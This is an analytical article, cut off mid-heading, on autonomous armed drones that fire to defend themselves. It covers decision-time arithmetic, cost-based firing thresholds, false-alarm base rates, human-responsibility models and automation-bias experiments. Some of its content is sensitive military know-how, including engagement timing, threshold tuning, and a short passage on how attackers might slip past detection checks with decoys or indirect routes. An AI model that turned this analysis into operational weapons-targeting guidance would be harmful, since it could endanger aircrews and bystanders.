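# Autonomous armed drones that defend themselves: split-second decisions and the risk to people

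## What it means for a drone to defend itself

An armed drone is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a weapon. Most are aircraft, though armed forces also put weapons on uncrewed boats and ground vehicles. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, counted at least 20 countries with armed aerial drones. Opponents shoot at armed drones, and designers have begun to give them ways to detect and respond to attacks. Some responses harm nobody, but others involve firing a weapon, within seconds, at something that no person has had much chance to identify.

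The Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran and flies against Ukraine, is a one-way attack drone that explodes on its target. Ukrainian border guards brought down one that carried an R-60, a Soviet heat-seeking air-to-air missile, mounted facing backwards. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Reverses R-60 Missiles on Shahed Drones to Counter Ukrainian Helicopters*, the missile's likely purpose is to hit the helicopters and light aircraft that hunt such drones. This version has one camera in the nose, another behind the launcher, and a radio modem that sends the video to a distant operator.

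Suppose a drone's rear camera picks up a small shape, gaining fast. It may be an uncrewed interceptor, or a light aircraft with a crew that is farther off but fills the same few pixels. In one chase, reported by Safronov (2026) in *1020th Brigade’s Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*, a Ukrainian jet interceptor caught a jet-powered Geran-5 at 430 km/h. At that speed, an aircraft covers a kilometre in a little over eight seconds. In the time left, the drone can dodge, jam, shoot, or carry on and probably be destroyed.

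Some drones already dodge interceptors. Wreckage of a Russian Zala Z16 reconnaissance drone contained an extra optical module that detects interceptors and triggers a programmed evasive manoeuvre, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Modify UAVs to Protect Against Ukrainian Interceptor Drones*. Rostec, the Russian state arms corporation, claims that a rear camera and a radio detector on its Supercam S180 warn the operator early enough to "easily evade" a pursuer. This is a seller's claim from an arms exhibition, relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians unveil upgraded Supercam reconnaissance drone with camera to evade interceptors* (2026). Russian units have also fitted drones with jammers meant to blank the interceptor pilot's video, which can work only against interceptors whose pilots rely on video. Ukrainian crews kept shooting the drones down anyway, according to Militarnyi's *Russians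 Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems*. Larger aircraft have room for more defences, and the maker of the American MQ-9 Reaper sells a self-protection pod whose options include flares, Task & Purpose reported.

A force can also accept the loss of a drone. Experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* thought Reapers were worth using even when Iran shot them down, because they freed crewed aircraft from loitering over targets. But a force still has ordinary reasons to want its drones back. Fortune (2025) put the price of a Reaper at about $30 million, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a senior US Air Force officer had told the Senate in May that about 135 remained and that he was "concerned".

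### Whose life the shot would save

An uncrewed drone that shoots to defend itself has nobody aboard whose life the shot would save. If the drone survives, its owner keeps a machine, but if it shot at a crewed aircraft, people may be dead. Much of the argument over whether drones should be able to shoot back depends on this fact, which is also the reason to distinguish three situations.

Drone self-defence is the use of force by or for an uncrewed vehicle against something that is attacking that vehicle. In the simplest case, a drone protects itself. In another, it protects other equipment that also has no one aboard. The EurAsian Times (2026) described missile-armed Gerans flying in a swarm with other drones that jam, scout, relay signals or serve as decoys, so that a missile on one drone can shield the rest.

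A drone can also use force to defend others, such as people, a base, a convoy or a crewed vehicle. This differs from self-defence because holding fire can kill too. Ukraine's robotic gun turrets, which do an equivalent job though they are not drones, have used machine vision to shoot down jet-powered Geran drones during attacks, according to UNN's *Air Force reported the first shootdowns of Russian jet-powered drones by turrets*. A turret that wrongly shoots at a passing aircraft does the same harm as a drone that makes the same mistake. But unlike the owner of a lone surveillance drone, the turret's owner can weigh that risk against the danger to people under the incoming drones.

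A drone's hardware can look the same whether it is protecting people or only itself. In a test that Defense One (2026) covered, a Reaper shot down aerial targets with cheap laser-guided rockets, which the drone's maker presented as a tool against one-way attack drones. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate APKWS on MQ-9A Reaper* (2026) credits the shots to the aircraft's remote human crews. A Reaper with those rockets could guard a base full of soldiers in the morning and only itself in the afternoon.

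The boundary between the categories is also blurred, because a drone's survival can affect people even when nobody is aboard. If a drone watching over a patrol is lost, soldiers may die an hour later as a result. If a Shahed survives because it hit the helicopter chasing it, it goes on to explode on its target. But any lives saved by a drone's survival are saved indirectly, through later events that may not happen, whereas the danger to a crew in the line of fire is immediate.

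### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The wording has barely changed since 2012; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision only dropped the word "human" before "operator". Under this definition, a weapon that selects its own target is autonomous even if a person is watching, but a weapon that steers itself toward a target a person has picked is not.

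People can be involved to three degrees. In the closest, a person approves each shot. The machine may find, track and rank possible targets, but it fires only at what an operator has chosen. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and academics speak of a human "in the loop". The missile-armed Shaheds seem to belong here. Ukrainian military intelligence found that the version carrying a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is built for manual control in real time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026). The person who launches the missile is on Russian territory, according to a Ukrainian warning quoted by The Aviationist (2026). That person approves only the launch, after which the missile homes in on heat by itself.

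Under supervision with a veto, the machine selects targets and fires unless someone stops it. Such a drone is called an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human "on the loop". The supervision's effectiveness depends on the veto window, the time in which the supervisor can still stop a shot the machine has chosen. If that window is shorter than the time a person needs to look, understand and press a button, the supervisor can't stop the shot.

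When jamming, distance or design leaves a drone with no human contact, people control it only through the limits they set before launch: where it may operate, what it may attack, and its firing threshold, which is how probable a threat must be before it fires. Lowering the threshold reduces drone losses but leads to more shots at harmless things. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Russian V2U as an example of a weapon that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

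A single drone can operate at different degrees of autonomy. The same Just Security article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which could carry out a whole mission alone, though a person reportedly approves each attack. Removing that approval step would require a change in policy and perhaps in software, but the drone would look the same from the outside.

None of these terms has a settled definition. Barrie and colleagues define a lethal autonomous weapon much more narrowly, as one that can sort legitimate targets from others and call off an attack that would kill too many civilians. A crude gun that fires at anything approaching fast enough would meet the Pentagon's definition but not theirs. The crew of an approaching aircraft would surely worry more about that gun than about a weapon that can tell targets apart, so the Pentagon's broader definition is more useful here. An article in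 War on the Rocks argues that the word "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the emphasis should be on human judgment before a weapon is deployed. That is a fair description of a homing missile, but a drone under attack would be relying on a judgment that someone made hours earlier about an aircraft that had not yet appeared.

### Attacks that leave little time

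Militaries justify automatic defence mainly as a response to two kinds of attack. A time-critical attack will succeed unless defenders respond within seconds or minutes. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that defenders cannot handle them one by one. The Pentagon's directive relies on the phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks", but its glossary does not define it, which leaves some room to decide afterwards whether an attack qualified.

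Late detection can reduce the time to react as much as speed does. Some of Iran's anti-aircraft missiles use passive optical and infrared sensors, which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, do not give a target the advance warning that a radar does. Delay on the control link also leaves less time to react, because the operator sees a pursuer late. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drones are trying to dogfight. They probably can’t beat F-16s* (2026) puts the video lag on the armed Shaheds at several seconds.

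Saturation overloads a supervisor's attention. A supervisor with one minute to deal with ten incoming objects has six seconds for each, even if none of them is especially fast. UNN reported that Ukraine's air force counted about 50 jet-powered drones a night on two successive nights in October 2026. Whether 50 drones saturate a defence depends on how many arrive together in one place and how many guns and people defend it.

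### How people get hurt

A drone that shoots to protect itself can hurt people in five main ways, and they call for different remedies.

A drone that defends itself can mistake a crewed aircraft or vehicle for a threat. It might fire on an airliner, an ambulance helicopter, or a lorry driving quickly toward a ground robot. This is the clearest kind of unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack.

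A drone can also identify a threat correctly and kill the people in it. Ukrainian crews shoot at Shahed drones with door-mounted machine guns from Mi-8 and Mi-24 helicopters. UNN's *The Russian Ka-52 failed to shoot down the Ukrainian FP-1* (2026) describes an August 2026 video in which a Russian Ka-52 attack helicopter tried to destroy a Ukrainian FP-1 long-range drone. A drone that shot back at one of these helicopters would be shooting at its crew. The attacker's operator may also be a target if the drone or a partner fires at the place the attack came from. Better recognition software does not solve this problem, because the drone has already identified the threat correctly. Some rules limit defensive weapons to materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but it is disputed whether a helicopter with a crew inside counts as equipment.

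Missiles and shells that miss, and the wreckage of any aircraft shot down, can fall on bystanders. The Ka-52's missile failed to hit the FP-1, possibly because the drone gives off little heat, and the crew switched to their cannon.

Friendly forces are at risk because they are often the nearest thing in the sky. A Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter on 1 October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026). In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a friendly-fire incident from his time leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. The information from radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team was consistent, he authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet. The Su-35 is a crewed aircraft and Ramos gave the authorisation himself, so neither case is evidence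 against automation in particular. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. Drones over Ukraine operate in less favourable conditions, because they share the air at low level with helicopters, light aircraft, interceptors and decoys.

Finally, a government may retaliate for the loss of a drone and call it self-defense, even when the drone did nothing to protect itself. The War Zone quoted US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as calling its strikes on Iranian radar and drone-control sites "self-defense". The strikes responded to a series of Iranian actions that included shooting down an uncrewed American MQ-1. A drone able to survive an attack would arguably remove one cause of escalation, but it would probably create a worse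 one if it survived by killing a pilot.

### Why most of the evidence is indirect

There is still very little public evidence of drones defending themselves. Euromaidan Press counted three documented missile-armed Shaheds in the five months to May 2026 and found no evidence that any had fired at an aircraft. Those drones had remote operators in any case. No public record exists of drones firing in self-defence without a human decision. Such a record, if it included misses and mistakes, would answer most of the questions here.

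Other evidence has to be used instead. Calculations can show how many seconds are available for a decision at given ranges and speeds, and how reliable a sensor must be for most of its alarms to be real, but the results depend on the accuracy of the numbers used. Experiments on people who supervise fast machines can measure how often they catch errors and how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. These experiments take place in laboratories, without the danger of combat.

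Accidents with older automated air defences are the closest thing to a real test, because those systems were in service and people died. However, the systems mostly guarded people, so their crews had a reason to fire that a lone drone lacks. Combat reports show what armies have built, but they come largely from one side's intelligence service, from wreckage or from a manufacturer. Legal and ethical argument can settle whether a shot would be permissible if the facts were known, but they often aren't known at the moment of firing. Government rules show what officials have allowed, but they are weak evidence of what a crew does when it has four seconds left to decide.

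## How many seconds there are, and how sure the machine must be

The time for a decision starts when a defender's sensors pick up an attacker. It ends when the attacker is so close that stopping it no longer helps, either because the blast would reach the drone anyway or because an interceptor needs some distance to work. The time available is the distance between those two points, divided by the closing speed, which is how fast the gap shrinks:

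time available = (detection range − last useful interception range) ÷ closing speed

The three illustrations below use round numbers and describe no particular weapon.

| Illustration | Closing speed | Detection range | Last useful interception range | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attack drone | 40 m/s | 1,000 m | 200 m | 20 s |
| B. Missile | 270 m/s | 15 km | 1.5 km | 50 s |
| C. Rocket fired from close by | 250 m/s | 150 m | 0 m (a generous assumption) | 0.6 s |

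The missile is almost seven times as fast as the attack drone, but the defender has more than twice as long to respond because it sees the missile from fifteen times as far away. If the defender first saw the missile at 4 km, it would have about 9 seconds. A lone drone would probably have closer to 9 seconds, since a radar that can detect a missile at 15 km is more likely to be on a ship or at a base.

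Closing speed also depends on direction. An interceptor flying at 430 km/h behind a drone flying at 400 km/h gains about 8 m/s, so it needs 96 seconds to close a gap of 800 m. If the two meet head-on, closing the same gap takes 3.5 seconds.

Small cameras don't see very far. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid collisions. Its software can reliably track an object only once the object fills about 14 pixels, which happens at 287 m for a six-rotor drone and at 525 m for a larger drone that takes off vertically. In a head-on approach, the system has at most 14.35 seconds before collision with the first and 13.12 seconds with the second. A defender that had to stop the six-rotor drone 200 m away would have a little over 4 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a Bell 407 helicopter, the aircraft behind the software's performance figures, would fill 14 pixels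 at about 700 m. A helicopter with people aboard would therefore look about the same size as either drone when the camera could first track it reliably.

Radar gives more warning. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists commercial ground radars with advertised ranges of 2 to 10 km against small drones. A radar can usually detect an object well before it can classify it, however. The paper's example of an attacker is the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone that dives at 185 km/h, or about 51 m/s. If the defence can recognise the drone at 3 km, it has about 60 seconds before impact, and at 6 km about 120.

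Making a radar more sensitive extends its range but makes its alarms less trustworthy. Doubling the range means accepting echoes about sixteen times weaker, and when Gong and colleagues lowered the threshold that far, their radar screen filled with false alarms. They report that recognition software removed much of the clutter, but they were testing a radar they had built themselves.

### The veto window

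A supervisor has only the time that remains after the equipment's delays. In Gong and colleagues' account of a ground-based defence, the equipment's delay is the sum of the radar's processing time, the time a camera takes to find the object, the time needed to identify it, and the time the two sensors take to exchange data. The supervisor also loses time to the control link and to the interceptor's flight, because the interceptor must launch early enough to meet the attacker at the last useful range.

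Two of the delays in illustration A have published values. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) cites 1.16 seconds to detect and classify one drone from its signal. In its own simulations, checking one drone's status with a traffic-management system took about 2.5 seconds. The other two delays are assumptions: 2 seconds for video to reach a distant operator and a command to return, and 3 seconds for an interceptor averaging 67 m/s to fly 200 m. The delays total 8.66 seconds, leaving about 11 of the original 20 seconds for a veto. The several seconds of video lag on the armed Shaheds would shorten that window further. An interceptor that the operator could call off in flight would give some time back.

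Eleven seconds is enough for a person to look at one object. If six attackers arrive together and the supervisor takes them one at a time, each gets under 2 seconds on average. The supervisor could approve all six at once, but then nobody would have checked whether one of them is a friendly helicopter. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from an American policy group, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal shot. Under that rule, the supervisor has time for one attacker, or two at most.

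The equipment may also be slower than these figures. *Project SCOUT* (2026), a paper on an interceptor drone, describes an earlier drone hunter that did all its computing on board and processed only eight images a second. Cluttered backgrounds reduced its detection accuracy to 77%, and it often lost its target. An attacker flying at 40 m/s moves 5 m between images, and each time the tracker loses it, some of the identification has to start again. According to Gong and colleagues, the makers of AUDS, a British drone-jamming system, claim that it takes 15 seconds from detection to forced landing. That would leave 5 of the 20 seconds in illustration A for any human input.

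In illustration C there is no veto window. The rocket arrives in 0.6 seconds, about half the time the cited system needs to classify a drone. Any automatic response depends entirely on what people decided beforehand, which is why ARI exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets from its five-second rule.

### The firing threshold

Whoever makes the decision, a person or a machine, needs a standard for how much certainty is enough. Suppose the probability that an approaching object is a threat is p. If the system fires, there is a 1 − p chance that it has shot at something harmless, at a cost of C_false. If it holds fire, there is a chance p that a real attack gets through, at a cost of C_miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_false is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

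fire only if p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the rule in this form and credits it to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan points out that the costs need not be money. Only the ratio between them matters, so a designer can measure them in any unit.

If a drone protects only itself, and losing it counts as a harm of 1 while killing people by mistake counts as a harm of 1,000, the threshold for shooting is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9%. If the drone guards ten people and a wrong shot would also kill ten, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. If ten people are under attack and a wrong shot would kill one pilot, it falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so under this rule the drone could shoot at an object that is probably harmless. Many people would reject that last result, but it follows from counting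 every life equally and nothing else.

C_miss should include only the value that firing would save. If dodging would save the lone drone six times out of ten, firing protects only the remaining 40% of its value, and the confidence threshold for firing rises to 99.96%. A shot that often misses also protects less value, which raises the threshold too.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which is an easy mistake to make. A designer might count a destroyed drone as a loss when the system holds fire and the surviving drone as a gain when it shoots, which counts the same drone twice. Where ten lives are at stake on each side, the same mistake would lower the threshold for shooting from 50% to 33%.

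The rule also assumes that a correct shot does less harm than a missed threat, which is a safe assumption when the attacker is an uncrewed interceptor. But if the attacker is a helicopter with a crew, and the designer gives the crew's lives the same weight of 1,000, a correct shot does 1,000 units of harm and holding fire does 1. Elkan shows that the best policy in such a case is never to choose the more harmful action, however certain the identification, so the drone should not fire even at 100%. Whether an attacker's life should carry that weight is a moral question.

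The rule doesn't account for the option to wait. While the veto window is open, waiting does little harm, and the next few images may make the object's identity clearer, so a single attacker is best judged near the end of the window. With six attackers, the supervisor can't wait on all of them, so in a saturation attack the supervisor must decide with worse information as well as less time.

Some philosophers doubt that a probability is the right standard for lethal force. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) contrasts a system that acts on rational belief, which can fall short of knowledge, with one that fires only on criteria that only a man-made offensive weapon could meet. It also considers a mixed design, in which a drone navigates on rational belief but needs knowledge for riskier actions. The stricter standard is plausible for an incoming rocket, since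 few harmless things fly at 250 m/s from 150 m away. It is much harder to meet for a slow propeller aircraft, since many harmless aircraft also fit that description.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

When threats are rare, many of a system's alarms can be false even if it catches 99% of threats and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless objects. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the objects it tracks is hostile. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are hostile, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and 1% of those, also 99, set off an alarm. So half of the 198 alarms are false.

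An alarm that is right half the time is exactly at the 50% threshold for the drone guarding ten people, but far below the 99.9% needed for the drone guarding only itself. To reach 99.9% with the same detection rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless tracks, a thousandth of its current rate. Testers would need to run about 300,000 harmless tracks without one false alarm to have 95% confidence that it had reached that rate.

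The share of hostile tracks also changes from place to place. Where half of all tracks are hostile, the same detector's alarms are right 99% of the time. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a system's probabilities when the hostile share changes. For example, a system trained on data in which half the examples are hostile might give an object a 99% chance of being a threat. The corrected chance is 50% where 1 in 100 objects is hostile, and about 9% where 1 in 1,000 is. The correction works only if someone knows the new share and if threats and harmless objects each look the same as they did in the training data.

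The US Army's Patriot air defence system seems to have lacked such a correction. According to Breaking Defense, Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system, believes that much of its software came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Almost everything Safeguard's radar detected in the upper atmosphere would have been hostile, and one missile getting through could have killed millions. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and failing to stop a missile would have done far less harm, but the software stayed biased towards shooting. The smaller share of threats and the lesser harm from a miss should each have raised the threshold for firing.

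A probability threshold also works only if the system's scores are real probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that many classifiers produce scores that only rank cases from less to more likely. An object that scores 0.999 may look more threatening than nearly everything else the system has seen, even if only 80% of objects with that score turn out to be threats. Engineers can check the scores against recorded outcomes, but a drone that has rarely been attacked has few outcomes to use.

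### How much a person adds

Since the machine's alarms can be wrong so often, a human supervisor seems an obvious remedy. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to calculate how much difference the supervisor makes. In their worked example, an autonomous weapon classifies each object as a target or not. A person sees that classification, combines it with some information of their own, and makes the final decision on whether to fire.

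The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The human share of responsibility is:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon fires, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's verdict is known. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, and 1 if the person's choices are unrelated to the machine's verdicts. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. A supervisor who overrules it one time in ten, equally often for target and non-target verdicts, has a share of about 47%. If the supervisor overrules it one time in a hundred, the share is 8%.

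Douer and Meyer then calculated how often a perfectly rational person should overrule the machine. The answer depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and above triple it is close to zero. When the machine has less than a third of the person's sensitivity, the person is almost fully responsible. If the two are equally good, the person's share is 40% to 60%. If they are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, because a weak machine gives the person little reason to defer.

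The human share also rises when the person and the machine's designers value outcomes differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the share was under 10% if both had similar firing standards, but between 40% and 50% if their standards differed by more than a factor of ten. Standards could easily differ this much if a drone's designers cared mostly about getting it home and its supervisor cared mostly about not killing a pilot. The supervisor would then have good reason to overrule the machine, even though it is more sensitive.

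A person can therefore approve every shot and still contribute almost nothing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found in laboratory work that the model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did, although people with poor ability relied too little on a better machine.

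A high share isn't necessarily good. A supervisor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The share measures the person's influence, which is useful only if they know something the machine doesn't. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds a separate measure for accident investigations, of how reasonable a single decision was given what the person knew at the time. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available. An operator who fired on a convincing but false alarm could score well on this measure even if people died.

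Douer and Meyer's original model leaves out time, which they name as a subject for later work. For a drone under attack, this is the model's most serious gap. A shorter veto window presumably makes the person worse at telling targets apart, but not the machine. Someone who matches the machine's sensitivity when given 11 seconds may have only a third of it when given 2, and by the model's results their share of responsibility would then be close to zero.

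Requiring approval for a shot and allowing a veto are also equivalent in a model that leaves out time. But if the operator runs out of time, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, while one that waits for a veto does. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from a NATO-linked centre, favours approval because it keeps operators engaged, except where almost no time is left. The cost rule suggests a different exception. If a drone protects only itself and its threshold is 99.9%, it should not fire unless the operator responds with approval, however short the time. Firing by default is easier to defend when people will die if the weapon does nothing.

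### Shared errors, disguise and disputed costs

Adding a second sensor can greatly improve certainty if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. In the earlier example, where 1 in 100 tracks is hostile, an alarm from one detector is right half the time. If a second detector of the same quality also gives an alarm, the chance that the track is hostile rises to 99%. A third raises it to 99.99%, which is enough even for the lone drone. But if half of the harmless objects that set off the first detector also set off the second, two alarms together are right only about 66% of the time. Shared mistakes are likely when the detectors use similar cameras or learned from the same pictures.

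A supervisor can make the same mistakes as the machine. Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. A remote operator who sees only the drone's own video has no independent information, and so probably improves decisions less than their model predicts. A radio call to the local air-traffic controller might help more than a better screen, if there were time to make it.

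The formulas also don't account for an enemy that tries to look harmless, as a real one will. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested this with uncrewed attack boats that pose as ordinary vessels. It replayed recorded harmless approaches and then had each boat turn and run at its target. One check flagged boats that moved too fast, and another flagged boats that closed on the target too quickly. When the attackers kept to the speeds of fishing or sailing boats, the speed check caught none of the runs that began 6 or 12 nautical miles out. The closing-rate check caught all eight replays of each type, with median warnings of 20 and 35 minutes.

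In runs at about 30 knots, each check caught at least 93% of the boats wherever they turned, so a later turn mostly reduced the defender's warning time. That is encouraging for ships, which have minutes to spare, but a drone with 20 seconds can't give up many of them. The replayed attackers also ran straight at their target, and an enemy who knew about the closing-rate check might take an indirect route. An enemy who learns what makes a drone fire could also send cheap decoys to use up its ammunition, or fly so close to a civilian aircraft that the drone confuses the two.

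Even with perfect sensors, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each kind of mistake. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) shows how arbitrary that choice can look. In its example, a drone decides whether to follow a vehicle, with a penalty of 50 if the vehicle is friendly and 75 if it is civilian. The paper calls these numbers notional, and following someone is much less serious than shooting at them. The weight of 1,000 used above for people killed by mistake has no better basis. With a weight of 100, the lone drone's threshold would be 99%, and with 10,000 it would be 99.99%. Each tenfold increase in the weight allows the detector only a tenth as many false alarms, even though the percentages look similar.

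*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon could work out such weights itself by running many simulated scenarios before deciding whether to fire. In its test case, the more value the system places on protecting its own force, the more likely it is to shoot. Simulations like these could help commanders see the effects of a given weight, including how many wrong shots it would probably cause, but they can't show how many saved drones are worth one pilot. If the weapon calculated its own answer, it would be harder to find out who had chosen it.

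## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

Psychologists have found in experiments that people trust some machines too much and others too little, whereas the responsibility model assumes a supervisor who weighs the machine's recommendation perfectly. In a typical experiment, a participant makes a judgment, sees what a machine recommends, and then keeps or changes the answer.

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

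In most of these experiments, the machine acts only if a person approves, so hesitating does no harm. Experiments in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it are much harder to find, although a supervisor is likely to have a veto when a drone must respond within seconds.

### When people follow bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a drone strike. Participants saw eight images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They had no time limit for these decisions, but they could not see the symbols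 again. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

In a laboratory with 135 participants, people changed their identification of a target as civilian or hostile in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Among 423 people who took part online, the figure was 67%. The laboratory group's first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than random guessing. In more than 60% of disagreements, participants fired a missile at a target they had first called civilian or spared one they had first called hostile.

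People were most likely to give in to the robot when they were unsure. Those who changed their minds had been about 49% confident in their first answer, compared with 66% for those who held out. People were somewhat less willing to abandon a civilian identification than a hostile one. The robot's appearance made little difference, as a machine that showed its opinion only as text changed 65% of answers and a talking humanoid changed 68%. A plain screen in a drone operator's cabin would therefore probably not keep the operator from giving in.

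The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification. But the participants were in a similar position to a supervisor who has glimpsed something on a video feed and can't look again.

People defer less to recommendations when they can check the evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few visible features. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, that was wrong half the time, and they could keep or change their answer.

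Participants changed their answers, sometimes for the better, 23% of the time, and did so more often when the aircraft were harder to see. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, although the differences are only a few percentage points.

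The most relevant evidence on soldiers comes from a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. But these rates include trials in which the AI was right, about half the total, and so could not have misled anyone. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

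These rates don't measure exactly how persuasive the AI was, because some participants had already picked the same wrong answer. In untimed practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If they were as accurate when timed, the AI's advice led about a tenth of the cadets and a third of the civilians to abandon a correct answer. These rough estimates are well below the rates in the simulated drone strike. The obvious difference is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice against what they saw.

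### When people ignore good advice

People can also give too little weight to a machine that is better than they are. Douer and Meyer tested their responsibility model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle for 30 seconds and judged whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which was generally longer. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict, and the student made the final decision. Each student worked with two machines, one that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87%. Half of the students had rectangles that were easier to tell apart, which made them about as good as the better machine, while the rest were about as good as the worse one.

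When the weaker students worked with the better machine, the best policy would have given them a 12% share of the decision, but they kept 46%. They told good items from bad less well than the machine could alone, so they would have done better by copying the light. The stronger students kept 85% when they used the weaker machine, close to the best share of 87%.

These students had 100 trials with each machine and learned after each one whether they had been right. The participants in the simulated drone strike never found out how reliable the robot was. A drone's supervisor would probably be more like the second group, because attacks may be rare and nobody may ever confirm what an object was. Overtrust therefore seems the more likely danger for a new system with a good reputation.

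Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians. Those figures are hard to interpret because they count people who did not switch when the AI was right, and the totals suggest that this includes people who had already given the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

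Repeated false alarms give people a better reason to ignore a machine. Douer and Meyer distinguish compliance (responding when the machine raises an alarm) from reliance (doing other work while it is silent). False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed threats should weaken reliance. A supervisor who has learned that half of the alarms are false may stop treating them as urgent. If the supervisor can only veto the weapon's decision to fire, it may then fire while they are looking at something else.

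Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that professionals also perform significantly worse when automation is imperfect. With reliable automation, air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they did without it. Conflicts that the automation missed may have impaired their performance slightly more than its false alarms did, but the difference was marginal. The controllers watched for danger and acted on it themselves, and they were not supervising a weapon that would act if they did nothing.

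People seem warier of machines on moral questions than on identification. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood the issue. One wrote that it was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness." None reported following its advice blindly. This weighs against the overtrust findings, but people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it, so changes in their answers are better evidence than their explanations.

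### Time pressure and workload

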